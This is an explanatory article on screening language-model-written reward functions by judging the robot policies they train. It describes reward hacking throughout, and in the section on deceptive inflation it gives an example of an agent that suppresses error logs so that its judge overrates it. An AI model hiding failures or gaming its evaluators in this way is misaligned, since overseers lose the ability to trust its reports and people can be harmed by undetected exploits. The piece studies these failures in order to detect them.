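# Screening candidate reward functions by watching the policies they train

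## How candidate rewards are generated, trained and screened

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as the program controlling a robot arm, takes an action at each step, and a reward function (a piece of code or a learned model) returns a number for that step. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for picking an action in each situation, to maximize the total of these numbers. The designer never specifies the arm's movements, so the reward function has to capture whatever the designer wants the arm to do. Writing a good reward function is hard even for specialists. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% thought their own rewards were sub-optimal.

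Language models can now do much of this trial and error. In an automated reward search, a language model writes many candidate rewards, a simulator trains a policy on each, and a judge (a benchmark's score, a person or another model) rates how the policies behave. A screen then keeps the candidates whose policies look good and drops the rest. Ideally, it weeds out rewards that a policy can satisfy without behaving as intended.

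A robot arm that scratches a patient's itch can press too hard and still get most of the reward for force. In the scratching task from *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025), a suite of simulated care tasks, the robot must bring its tool to a point on the patient's arm, press there with 3 newtons (roughly the weight of a 300-gram object) and move the tool at 0.1 metres per second. The hand-written reward favours closeness to the target and, once the tool is close, adds a reward for the right speed and force. The force part has the form x·e^(−x), where x is the applied force divided by 3 newtons. It peaks at exactly 3 newtons and falls off slowly above that. An arm that presses with 6 newtons still gets 74% of the peak, although the benchmark's default range for what the patient prefers is 1.5 to 3.5 newtons.

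A short spike of force reduces the total reward even less. With the published weights, a perfect step earns about 1.54 points before any penalty for effort, and 0.54 of those points come from scratching. One step of crushing pressure therefore loses about half a point out of roughly 1,540 in a 1,000-step episode. In the experiments for *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), one policy from an automated search scored well on this reward even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons. Force isn't visible on video, so an arm in the right place, moving plausibly, can look like a success. Behaviour that earns high reward without doing what the designer intended is called an exploit.

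### The reward design problem

The standard statement of what a reward search is looking for predates language models by a decade. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated two things that people tend to run together: the reward, which the agent maximises while it learns, and the fitness, by which somebody outside values the result. In the notation that later work uses, the reward design problem is to

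choose R to maximise E[ F(A(R)) ].

R is a reward function from some set of possible ones. A is the learning procedure, which takes R and returns a trained policy. F gives that policy a number, and E averages over chance. (In the 2009 version F scores the agent's whole lifetime of learning, across a range of environments; the newer systems mostly score the finished policy.)

Singh and colleagues tested whether to use fitness, F, directly as the reward in a simulated 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness goes up by one for every step on which the agent is not hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness directly, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. The researchers trained agents on 3,240 different rewards, each assigning a value to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not, and compared the fitness the agents accumulated over 75,000 steps. Many rewards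 produced fitter agents than those that rewarded only eating. The best included a small penalty for thirst, 0.04 points per step while the agent was hungry, although F does not include thirst. When the reward for not being thirsty was too large, agents drank enough but ate too little.

A good reward need not resemble the goal, so nobody can identify one by checking whether it reads like the goal. This is a strong argument for screening by behaviour, which means training a policy and looking at what it does. But the test worked in the grid world because F was defined as the goal. The well-watered agents were exploiting their rewards, and the fitness count revealed this in every case.

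In robotics, F captures only what the designer can measure. In the itch example, it might be the share of steps on which the tool is on target and a contact condition holds, which doesn't measure whether the patient feels better or has a bruise. Ma and colleagues acknowledge in *Eureka* that their task metric may not fully match human intent. Maximising F(A(R)) harder does not close that gap, because the search selects only for F and meets the designer's other goals only if they happen to accompany a high F.

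### The loop

Ma and colleagues introduced Eureka in 2023, and most later systems either follow its design or were designed as alternatives to it. Eureka's loop has six stages.

Eureka gives a language model (GPT-4 in the original experiments) a description of the task in English and the source code of the simulated environment. Most environments come with a hand-written reward, called the reference reward, which Eureka removes from the code so that the model has to start from scratch. The model returns a reward function in Python, made up of named components. For a robot hand that must turn an object, these might be a reward for the right orientation, a reward for keeping the fingertips close and a penalty for spinning too fast. Eureka samples 16 such candidates at a time.

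The next step is verification, which at its simplest only checks whether the code runs. In every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the sixteen samples in the first round ran. A fuller check confirms that the code parses, accepts the right inputs and returns finite numbers within a time limit. These checks do not test whether the function rewards the right thing. A few systems also test the reward's content before training, but the basic loop judges it only by how the trained policy behaves.

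The third stage trains a policy on each surviving candidate and takes nearly all the computation. Eureka relies on a simulator that runs on graphics processors and speeds up learning by as much as a thousandfold, but not every environment allows that. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025; not the Ma who worked on Eureka) describes a search for rewards for a racing game, where a full training run takes about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStations. Each candidate got 300 epochs of training during the search, against 1,500 for the final policy, and the paper notes that the shorter runs have probably not converged. A screen that relies on these partly trained policies could pass a reward whose exploit takes longer to learn.

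Eureka then runs each trained policy, computes the benchmark score F (on its 20 two-handed manipulation tasks, whether the task succeeded) and keeps the single best candidate of the round. In one round from the experiments for *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the task was to press a button with a robot arm. The language model wrote eight rewards, all eight passed verification, and each was used to train a policy for a million steps. The best policy succeeded in 89% of its attempts and the worst in none. Eureka's rule kept the best candidate and dropped the other seven. The benchmark for this task counts an attempt as a success if the button registers as pressed on at least one step, so the 89% doesn't measure how the arm pressed the button or what it did afterwards.

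In the last stage, revision, the language model receives the winning reward and what Ma and colleagues call a reward reflection, a text that lists the value of each component and the benchmark score at intervals during training. If a component's value never changed, for example, the model can rescale or replace it. It may also alter a component's mathematical form or add a new component. The model then writes 16 new variants and the loop starts again. When the model received only the benchmark score instead of the full reflection, Eureka's average normalised score on one of its two task suites fell by 28.6%.

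For each environment, Eureka runs five searches from scratch, each with five rounds of 16 candidates, or 80 in total. The final reward is therefore the top scorer among up to 400 candidates. This kind of screen selects whichever reward in a large batch the judge scores highest, without testing whether that reward is acceptable.

### Who judges

Eureka judges candidates with a formula that somebody has to write. In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) call this a chicken-and-egg dilemma, because a designer who could write a good measure of fitness could arguably write a good reward just as easily. For example, people recognise good driving, one of the paper's three test cases, but struggle to define it. The researchers therefore use human judges instead. They also object to Eureka discarding all but one candidate, so they keep a population of rewards that the language model mutates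 and recombines.

People are slow to judge policies, and a search can produce hundreds of them, so two later systems use a vision-language model (VLM) instead, a model that takes images and text and answers in text. In the racing game, the instruction can be as loose as winning races with good sportsmanship, and the search had no fitness formula, so a VLM compares the trained drivers two at a time. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (RDA; Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem with Eureka. Policies that fail in quite different ways can produce the same numbers, so the numbers give the language model little information about what to repair. RDA's VLM breaks the instruction into subtasks, watches recorded runs of the policy (rollouts), scores each subtask from 0 to 1 and explains the score in words.

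| System | Judge | What the judge receives | What survives a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka, by Ma and colleagues | Benchmark score | Quantities that the score's formula reads from the simulator | The top scorer of 16 |
| REvolve, by Hazra and colleagues | People | Pairs of video clips, 30 to 40 seconds each | Every reward rated at or above the average of its sub-population |
| Gran Turismo, by Ma and colleagues | VLM | Video at ten frames a second and driving data, for two agents at a time | The top-ranked agent's reward |
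| RDA, by Lee and colleagues | VLM | Video of several rollouts and logs of the reward's components | The reward with the highest mean subtask score, out of 4 or 8 |

REvolve and the Gran Turismo system both turn pairwise comparisons into a ranking. REvolve uses Elo ratings, as in chess. The racing system fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agent a strength b and sets the probability that agent i beats agent j at b_i / (b_i + b_j). In both systems, the result serves as F.

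The judge is whatever rates the behaviour, and its ratings determine which rewards are kept. The other sources of feedback affect only later candidates. In the racing system, the VLM chooses the winner of each round, then a person comments on that winner, and the comment goes into the next prompt. Eureka's training statistics likewise shape the next batch without ranking the current one.

These systems are hard to compare from their own papers because each used its own tasks, language model and training method. BIRD, the framework behind *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, makes comparison somewhat easier. Researchers at the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic released it in October 2026. It re-implements 14 published methods as settings of one shared loop, so methods that select candidates in the same way run the same selection code. The paper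 tests six of them on four suites of simulated robot tasks, with matched amounts of policy training for all but one method. Of the 12 methods in BIRD that learn from trained policies, eight rank candidates with a formula, the benchmark score.

BIRD runs an automated variant of REvolve that uses the benchmark score where Hazra and colleagues used people, so its figures for REvolve are evidence about the search method and not about human judges. BIRD also lists its coverage of only robotic control as a limitation. The other systems here are restricted in roughly the same way, to simulated robots, simulated driving and a racing game. Whether their lessons carry over to rewards for, say, language models is a separate question.

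### Visible and hidden exploits

A judge that only watches video would pass the itch-scratching arm, but a judge with a force reading and a limit would catch it. Video can also reveal a failure that a measured signal misses. In work by Lee and colleagues, a simulated humanoid was instructed to walk up to a package and push it gently to a target. A reward from Eureka produced a policy that threw the package there. The throw passes the benchmark's success check because the package arrives, but anyone who watches the clip can see the problem.

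Whether an exploit is obvious or subtle depends on the judge. An exploit is visible to a judge if the judge usually notices it, and hidden if the judge usually passes it. A judge's detection rate for a given kind of exploit is the share of those exploits it rejects. A judge can also wrongly reject an honest reward, which is one whose policy does the task as intended.

A judge may pass an exploit because it never receives the evidence or because it misreads it. A camera does not record force, and a success signal that fires when an object arrives does not record that the object was thrown. Even when the evidence is available, a tired rater or a weak VLM might misread it. More sensors help with the first problem but do little for the second. The simulator usually already computes the missing quantity. Assistax, for example, computes contact force at every step, so a designer who thinks of bruises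 can add it to the score, but designers cannot do the same for exploits they have not thought of.

It is not obvious in advance whether a screen removes hidden exploits as well as visible ones. Both kinds may share a cause. For example, a carelessly written reward that lets the arm flail may also let it press too hard, so a judge who rejects the flailing gets rid of both. If the two kinds are unrelated, the screen leaves the hidden exploits in place. Worse, if pressing hard keeps the tool steady on its target, the arm that hurts the patient may look on video like the best scratcher of the batch, and a search that keeps the top scorer will pick it.

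## Calculating what a passed screen shows

The value of a pass depends on how common each kind of reward was in the batch and how often the judge passes each kind. For a single round of search, in which the judge rates every policy once, the calculation is simple arithmetic. It is more complicated for systems that revise rewards between rounds.

### Pass or fail

Suppose that a search produces 100 candidate rewards for the itch-scratching arm. Twenty lead to the intended behavior, 60 lead to an exploit that the judge can see, such as flailing, and 20 lead to a hidden exploit, such as pressing too hard. The judge watches video and passes 90% of the policies that behave as intended, 10% of the visible exploits and 90% of the hidden ones. These numbers are illustrative, but the two 90% rates match because a judge that cannot see force has no obvious reason to reject the hard-pressing arm more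 often than the gentle one.

| | Honest | Visible exploit | Hidden exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the screen | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Pass rate | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| After the screen | 18 | 6 | 18 |

The screen is useful here, since it reduces flawed rewards from 80% to 57% of the pool. But hidden exploits, the kind of flaw the judge misses, rise from a quarter of the flawed rewards to three quarters.

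Checking the survivors with the same judge would make them look better than they are. The judge rejected 58 of the original 100. If it viewed the 42 survivors again, and its mistakes were independent of its earlier ones, it would reject about nine (21%), although 57% of the survivors are flawed.

A simple rule gives the balance between any two kinds of candidate. The number of hidden exploits that survive is the number in the batch times their pass rate, and the same goes for honest rewards. Dividing one by the other gives

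odds of hidden to honest after the screen = odds before × (pass rate of hidden ÷ pass rate of honest).

This is Bayes' rule in its odds form. The batch size and the number of visible exploits cancel out. In the example, the odds of hidden exploits to honest rewards are 20:20 before the screen, and the ratio of their pass rates is 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1, so the odds stay even. For visible exploits, the ratio of pass rates is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, so the odds of visible exploits to honest rewards fall from 3:1 to 1:3.

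A pass/fail screen therefore favours hidden exploits over honest rewards only if it rejects honest rewards more often. Hidden exploits make up a larger share of the flaws after the screen only because the screen removes visible ones. The chance that a randomly picked candidate is a hidden exploit rises from 20% before the screen to 43% after it, but the chance that it is an honest reward rises by the same amount.

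The ratio of pass rates can be above or below 1. If pressing hard keeps the tool steady, an honest policy will slip off the target more often and look clumsier. Suppose the judge then passes only 60% of honest policies but still passes 90% of the hard-pressing ones. Starting from 20 of each, 12 honest rewards and 18 hidden exploits survive, so the screen has changed the odds from even to 3 to 2 in favour of the exploit.

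The ratio moves the other way when a flaw the judge cannot see shares a cause with one it can. Suppose that half of the rewards that let the arm press too hard also let it flail. The judge rejects most of these for the flailing, even though it cannot see the excess force. The overall pass rate for rewards that let the arm press too hard drops from 90% to about 50%, and the odds of that flaw against honest rewards fall by almost half. This is the main way a screen can remove exploits its judge cannot see, and it works only to the extent that the two flaws occur in the same rewards.

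### When honest rewards are rare

On a hard task, few of the rewards a language model writes will produce the intended behaviour. Suppose 1% of candidates are honest, 94% lead to visible exploits and 5% lead to hidden ones. Policies that fail at the task can count as visible exploits here, because the judge treats them the same way. With the same pass rates as before, the pool changes as follows.

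| | Honest | Visible exploit | Hidden exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any screen | 1% | 94% | 5% |
| After one screen | 6% | 64% | 30% |
| After a second screen | 14% | 16% | 70% |

After one screen, most surviving candidates still have exploits of a kind the judge can detect. When a flaw is very common, a judge that catches 90% of cases still passes more flawed candidates than there are good ones. Medical tests for rare diseases have the same base-rate problem.

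A second screen removes most of the remaining visible exploits, leaving a pool that consists mainly of hidden ones. More screens of the same kind would hardly help. The judge passes hidden exploits as often as honest rewards, so the odds of hidden to honest stay at 5 to 1, and the honest share can never rise above one in six. Even with every visible exploit gone, a half-honest pool would require the judge to pass hidden exploits only a fifth as often as honest rewards, or 18% of the time instead of 90%. That would take better evidence, such as a force reading.

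The figures for the second screen are also correct only if its errors are independent of the first screen's. Independence is a reasonable assumption if a tired rater misses a flailing arm by chance and another rater watches it later. The assumption fails if the judge misses certain clips for a lasting reason, such as a camera angle that hides the flailing. If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same policy, the second screen changes nothing, and the pool stays at 6%, 64% and 30%.

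### Keeping the top scorer

Eureka, the Gran Turismo system and RDA keep the top scorer of each round instead of applying a pass mark. This matters a lot if policies with hidden exploits look better than honest ones.

The simplest case rests on strong assumptions:

- Each candidate independently has a 5% chance of being a hidden exploit.
- The judge scores every hidden exploit above every other policy, without noise.
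- The search keeps only the top scorer.

The winner is then an exploit whenever the batch contains at least one. The chance that a batch of K candidates contains none is 0.95 multiplied by itself K times, so

chance that the winner is an exploit = 1 − 0.95^K.

If each candidate independently has a 5% chance of being an exploit, a batch of 16 has a 56% chance of containing at least one, and a batch of 80 has a 98% chance. A full Eureka search has 80 candidates, although Eureka revises its rewards between rounds. If the other 95% of candidates reward the intended behavior and a pass/fail screen passes both kinds equally often, a random choice among the survivors would be an exploit 5% of the time, whatever the batch size.

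The assumption that every exploit outscores every honest policy is the weakest of the three. Honest policies and exploits both vary in quality, and the judge's scores are noisy. In a slightly more realistic model, the apparent scores of honest policies follow a bell curve, and those of hidden exploits follow the same curve shifted up or down. The table shows how often the winner is an exploit if 5% of candidates are hidden exploits and the rest are honest.

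| Average apparent score of hidden exploits, compared with honest policies | 16 candidates | 80 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation lower | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Equal | 5% | 5% |
| 1 standard deviation higher | 19% | 30% |
| 2 standard deviations higher | 38% | 72% |
| 3 standard deviations higher | 51% | 93% |
| Always higher | 56% | 98% |

Ranking amplifies whatever difference the judge perceives. If hidden exploits look somewhat worse than honest policies, ranking protects against them better than a pass mark does, and a larger batch helps. If they look better, a larger batch makes things worse. Anyone running such a search therefore needs to know whether the exploit also improves what the judge measures. For example, pressing hard gives an arm an advantage if it also reduces wobble, but not if the arm looks the same on video.

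Noise in the judge's scores makes the screen less likely to pick an exploit. If a less reliable judge doubles the spread of apparent scores, an exploit's advantage shrinks from two standard deviations to one, and the chance of picking an exploit from 16 candidates falls from 38% to 19%. But noise also makes it harder to tell good honest policies from mediocre ones, so adding it doesn't solve the problem.

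The table assumes that honest policies are plentiful. On the hard task with one honest reward for every five hidden exploits, a hidden exploit wins about five times in six even without a scoring advantage, provided visible exploits score too low to compete.

Ranking can also help at first and then do harm as the number of draws grows. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, works through an exact example with five possible outputs of a language model. In order of increasing score, the outputs occur 50%, 30%, 16%, 3.5% and 0.5% of the time, and their true values are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. The scorer orders the three common outputs correctly and overrates the two rare ones. The chance that a given output is selected from n draws is F^n − G^n, where F is the chance that one draw scores no higher than that output and G is the chance that it scores lower.

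A single draw has an average true value of 0.31. According to the formula, the best of 8 draws has a true value of 0.68, because the worthless common output rarely wins. The apparent score always rises with the number of draws, but the true value falls to 0.63 with 16 draws, 0.32 with 80, and 0.14 with 400, which is well below the average for a single draw.

Real scorers are not always wrong in this way. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same selection rule for language models, which sample N answers and return the one that a reward model scores highest. In its basic model, the score is the true value plus an independent error, and the true value has an upper limit. If the errors follow a bell curve, a larger N keeps improving the winner. If they follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, the improvement levels off. If the tails are heavier still,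 the winner's true value eventually falls back to the pool's average, because an extreme score then mostly reflects an extreme error. Even with bell-curve errors, the winner can be worse than a random pick if the errors are largest for the worst candidates.

A few hidden exploits with excellent apparent scores act like a heavy tail. Gui and colleagues prove a bound of the same form as the calculation above. If two scorers differ only in how they treat the top fraction δ of candidates, the expected true values of their winners differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N of the full range. A flaw that affects the top 1% of candidates therefore has little effect until N approaches 100, so testing a screen on a small batch first can miss exploits that a larger run would include. If 1% of candidates are hidden exploits, a batch of 16 has a 15% chance of including at least one, while 400 independent draws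 have a 98% chance.

When Gui and colleagues examined real answers to tasks with checkable solutions, a larger N rarely made the winner worse, and did so only in code generation. This is some evidence that the worst rows of the table are not typical. But the pools held 32 answers per question, too few to show much about rarer flaws. The answers were also written by language models, and policies trained on a flawed reward may be worse, because training pushes them towards behaviour that the reward overvalues.

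### Why a worse policy can look better

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formally explains where the judge's mistakes come from. The paper is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of an agent's runs and training steers the agent towards whatever they prefer. Lang and colleagues assume that a person sees only part of each run, forms a belief about the rest, and rates the run by its expected value under that belief. Earlier theory assumed that people see everything that happened.

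A policy then has a true return, J, which is the average value of its runs, and an apparent return, J_obs, which is the average value that the judge attributes to them. For a single run, the overestimation error is the amount by which the judge's rating exceeds the true value, or zero if it does not exceed it. The underestimation error is the amount by which the rating falls short, or zero if it does not fall short. Averaging over runs gives

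apparent return = true return + overestimation − underestimation.

A policy can therefore raise its apparent return by doing better, by causing more overestimation or by causing less underestimation. Lang and colleagues name two harmful cases, each defined by comparing a policy with a reference policy:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher overestimation error than the reference and also a higher apparent return.
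- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower underestimation error than the reference but a lower true return. It has sacrificed real performance to make a better impression. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting on last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

Their main example is an agent that works in a computer's terminal. It has to install graphics drivers and then, if worthwhile, CUDA, a software package that needs those drivers. The judge sees only the log. The agent can stop after the drivers, install CUDA normally, or install CUDA with a command that suppresses error messages. Installing the drivers is worth 1 point, and CUDA another 10. If the CUDA installation fails, the agent loses 5 points if the log shows the failure and, in the version worked here, 6 if the agent hides it.

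Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. The normal installation has a true return of 1 + 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 3.5. The log records what happened, so the apparent return is also 3.5. Hiding errors has a lower true return of 1 + 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 3.

But when a hidden failure occurs, the log shows only the drivers, just as it would if the agent had stopped there. If the judge considers the two explanations equally likely, it averages the value of stopping (1) and the value of a hidden failure (−5) and rates the run at −2, which is 3 points too high. This happens in half of the runs, so the judge overestimates the return by 1.5 on average, and the apparent return is 3 + 1.5 = 4.5. Because of this deceptive inflation, the policy that hides its errors looks one point better than the honest installation, although it is half a point worse.

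A more suspicious judge would fix this particular case. With these values, hiding errors no longer seems advantageous once the judge puts the probability that a silent log conceals a failure above five sixths. But suspicion can also count against the best policy. Suppose that CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time and the judge is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. The best policy is then to stop after installing the drivers, which produces a silent log every time.

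| Policy | True return, 50% success | Apparent return, 50% suspicion | True return, 10% success | Apparent return, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

A suspicious judge rates the normal installation highest because the judge can be certain from the log that nothing was hidden, which is an example of overjustification. This installation usually fails and has a true return of −2.5. A suspicious judge lowers the pass rate of hidden exploits, but also that of honest policies whose good behaviour leaves no trace. Under the odds rule, only the ratio of these two rates matters.

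Theorem 4.5, the paper's best-known result, concerns a policy that RLHF has trained to have the highest possible apparent return. If the judge's observations are determined by the state and that policy is not truly optimal, then it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a truly optimal policy. The theorem does not apply directly to reward search, because a screen does not find the policy with the highest possible apparent return. It only chooses among the few dozen policies produced by training on the candidate rewards, so it selects for the judge's errors much less strongly than training on the judge's ratings would.

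The lemma behind the theorem does carry over, because it holds for any two policies. If policy 1 is truly worse than policy 2 but looks better to the judge, then policy 1 must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to policy 2. The proof takes the equation for apparent return, writes it down for each policy and subtracts:

(overestimation₁ − overestimation₂) + (underestimation₂ − underestimation₁) = (apparent₁ − apparent₂) + (true₂ − true₁).

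Both brackets on the right are positive by assumption, so at least one on the left must be positive. In a screen, policies 1 and 2 are trained on two candidate rewards. If the screen prefers the worse policy, the judge must have overrated that policy or underrated the other.

The same subtraction shows that a worse policy can rank first only if its extra evaluation error is at least as large as its loss in true return, an inequality stated in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). In the terminal, the error was 1.5 and the loss 0.5. A judge must therefore make a large error to prefer a much worse policy. With the 3,000-newton arm, a video-only judge easily makes an error that large, because it gives no weight to the injury.

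The algebra works for any rating on the same scale as the true return, whether or not the judge is human. An Elo rating or a subtask score between 0 and 1 would need conversion first. The word "deceptive" does not imply that the policy intends anything. In a single round of reward search, training never involves the judge, so the policy cannot have learned to fool the judge.

Knowing what the judge believes is not always enough to correct its ratings. Lang and colleagues tested four small cases with a simulated human, and ordinary RLHF learned the wrong policy in all of them. They then gave the learning system an exact model of what the human could see and believe. It learned the right policy in three cases, but in the fourth, with 50% success and 50% suspicion, it still hid its errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not error messages are suppressed, so without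 a fuller log, the human's feedback cannot show how much value to assign to each outcome.

### The winner's score is too high even without exploits

A judge can be right on average about every candidate and still overrate the winner. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that when someone picks the option with the highest estimate, and the estimates are unbiased but noisy, that option will on average be worse than its estimate. An option often wins partly because its estimate happened to be too high.

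In Smith and Winkler's simplest illustration, three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart. Their 2007 correction replaced figures in the original paper that were too low. It gives a disappointment of 0.54 when neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart, and the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time. When they are three standard deviations apart, the disappointment is 0.07 and the best option has the highest estimate 98% of the time.

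Larger batches make this worse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive a formula for it. If the true values of K candidates have a standard deviation of s and the measurement errors have a standard deviation of e, both following bell curves, then

expected overstatement = m × e² ÷ √(s² + e²),

where m is the average maximum of K draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16. If s and e are equal, half of the winner's measured lead over the batch average is luck.

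In robotics, this affects success rates. Suppose that 16 policies each have a true success rate of 80% and the benchmark tests each on 20 attempts. The top policy will score about 94% on average. A designer who takes this score as the policy's true success rate will overestimate it by about 14 percentage points, even though no policy has exploited a flaw in the reward or the benchmark.

Hu and Tang measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each generation, a model wrote four new versions, and the system kept the best if it scored higher than the current one. When the system used 16 items for selection, the gain on those items from changes accepted in the first generation exceeded the gain on 600 separate test items by 9.1 percentage points on average. The excess was 3.2 points with 64 items and 0.1 with 256. Results for individual settings varied by several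 points around these averages, but the trend matches the theory.

One standard remedy is to retest the winner on rollouts that weren't used to select it, which gives an unbiased estimate of its score. The other, which Smith and Winkler recommend, is a Bayesian adjustment that pulls each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and pulls harder on noisier estimates. If all the estimates are equally noisy and the same value was expected for every candidate, the adjustment lowers the winner's estimated value without changing which candidate wins.

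Neither remedy deals with hidden exploits, because those errors aren't random. Wahi points out that a scorer that adds the same constant to every true value still ranks the candidates correctly. The constant can do harm if the pass mark is fixed, because more bad candidates will then reach it. When errors differ between candidates and persist, selection favours the winner partly for its bias, as *Decision System Engineering* (2026) notes in a discussion of auctions. New rollouts would bring the lucky policy's 94% back to about 80%, but a judge without a force reading would rate the hard-pressing arm just as highly on the hundredth video as on the first.

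## Screening by benchmark scores and training statistics

Screening by benchmark score takes the least effort, because the simulator computes the score for every policy and nobody has to watch a video. In Eureka's tasks, the score is usually computed by a line of code. A cabinet counts as open once its door passes a set position, and a humanoid told to run is scored on the distance it gains. The search also records statistics during training. These show how the policy reached its score, and a careful reader can sometimes use them to find a flaw that the score doesn't reveal.

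### Reading the training log

Eureka's reward reflection records the success rate and the value of each reward component at ten points in training. Ma and colleagues tell the language model to rewrite the whole reward if the success rate stays near zero, to rescale, rewrite or drop any component that hardly changes, and to rescale any component that is much larger than the others.

One published log comes from a simulated humanoid that had to run as fast as possible. Its reward was e^v + e^h, where v is forward speed in metres per second and h is torso height in metres.

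| | 1st point | 3rd point | 5th point | 10th point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed component | 1.05 | 30.09 | 101.08 | 204.21 |
| Posture component | 3.26 | 3.28 | 3.27 | 3.27 |
| Benchmark score | −0.05 | 2.31 | 3.20 | 3.67 |

By the end, speed supplied 98% of the reward. A robot whose torso sank to the floor would lose about 2.3 points per step, but running about one centimetre per second faster would make up the loss. The torso stayed up, at about 1.2 metres, but the posture component had almost no effect on its height. GPT-4 identified the flat posture values, rebalanced the two components and added a penalty for energy use. The best score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

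A component whose value stays flat isn't always useless. In another of Eureka's logs, a robot hand had to turn an object to a series of target orientations, and the reward had a single component for getting the orientation right. That component reached 0.31 by the second point and then stayed between 0.30 and 0.34, while the number of consecutive successes climbed from 0.83 to 8.83. The component was useless by the second rule, but GPT-4 kept it and added a penalty for spinning the object faster than 5 radians per second.

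The new penalty mistakenly shrinks as the object spins further above the speed limit. It is zero below the limit and e^(−10(ω − 5)) above it, where ω is the speed of rotation. The policy loses about 1 point per step just over the limit, but only 0.00005 at 6 radians per second. The best score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43, so anyone screening by score would count the revision as an improvement. The log of components would not reliably reveal the problem either, because a penalty near zero could mean that the object turns slowly or that it turns far too fast. A log of the speed itself would show which was happening.

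It is unclear how much the component curves help even with their intended job of guiding revisions. Eureka did much worse without them. But when *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 design choices on nine tasks, feedback on individual components showed no clear benefit. Only four choices clearly helped:

- giving the language model four turns of history;
- summarising the feedback;
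- ranking by task success;
- evaluating each policy at the moment in training when it earned most from its own candidate reward.

The tests used different tasks and language models, which may explain the disagreement. Both measured benchmark scores, so neither shows whether the curves reveal exploits. The last of the four choices is also risky for screening, because a policy may be exploiting a flawed reward most when it scores highest on it.

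### Different behaviour, same score

A score depends on only a few quantities from each rollout. Two policies that produce the same values of those quantities equally often get the same score, even if they differ in every other way, and running more rollouts doesn't distinguish them.

One example is the humanoid that Lee and colleagues told to push a package, which threw it instead. By contrast, one of Eureka's two-handed tasks requires one hand to throw an object to the other rather than roll it across, but the success formula checks only that the object comes within 3 centimetres of its goal. Neither task's score shows whether the object was thrown.

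The gap between the score and the task is wider for the kettle task, in which two robot hands must pour water, represented by small balls, from a kettle into a bucket. The formula counts a success when the spout is within 5 centimetres of the bucket, so a policy that brings the kettle over and never tips it gets the same full marks as one that pours every ball in. A policy that knocks the kettle away also gets the same score as one that never touches it, which is zero.

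### High-scoring humanoids that do not walk

The clearest evidence of how much a score can miss comes from HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used two of them, crawling through a tunnel and walking. Each task's reference reward multiplies terms for posture, forward speed close to 1 metre per second, and low effort. Search methods with access to a score ranked their candidates by the total of this reward.

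Two of the researchers then rated video clips of 67 learned policies. Nine had earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but their robots flailed frantically, and the raters judged all nine unnatural, giving each at most 2 on a five-point scale.

Reinforcement learning often finds strange solutions, so the training might have been at fault. To rule this out, the researchers wrote two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both received about as much reference reward as the learned policies. These movements therefore score well under the reference reward itself, whether or not a reward search produced them.

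Nine policies is a small sample. Even if 28% of all high-scoring policies moved naturally, a random sample of nine would contain none that did about one time in twenty. A bigger limitation is that the low scorers moved no more naturally. Of the 73 naturalness ratings given on HumanoidBench, 70 were the lowest possible, so the searches had produced almost no natural gaits for a screen to choose. Under the odds rule, the pass rate for unnatural gaits is clearly too high, but the pass rate for natural ones is unknown. A humanoid that walked properly might outscore all nine. The experiment shows that a high score is poor evidence of walking, but it doesn't show whether flailing scores higher than walking.

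The same paper also defines a separate benchmark score for these tasks, based on average forward speed (for crawling, multiplied by the share of time spent in the tunnel). Rocking in place should score close to zero, but hopping backwards in the right direction would presumably still pass.

### What numbers can and cannot catch

Numbers are most useful for contact force, exact speed and events that last a single step, which are the hardest things to see on video. Besides its reference reward, Assistax includes a reward that models the patient's preferences, and the 3,000-newton arm scored poorly on it. That score would have exposed the exploit, but the search did not rank candidates by it.

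The way a log summarises a quantity also matters. If an arm presses with the ideal 3 newtons for 999 steps and with 3,000 newtons for one, the average force is about 6 newtons, which looks only slightly too high. Logging the maximum as well would reveal the 3,000-newton press.

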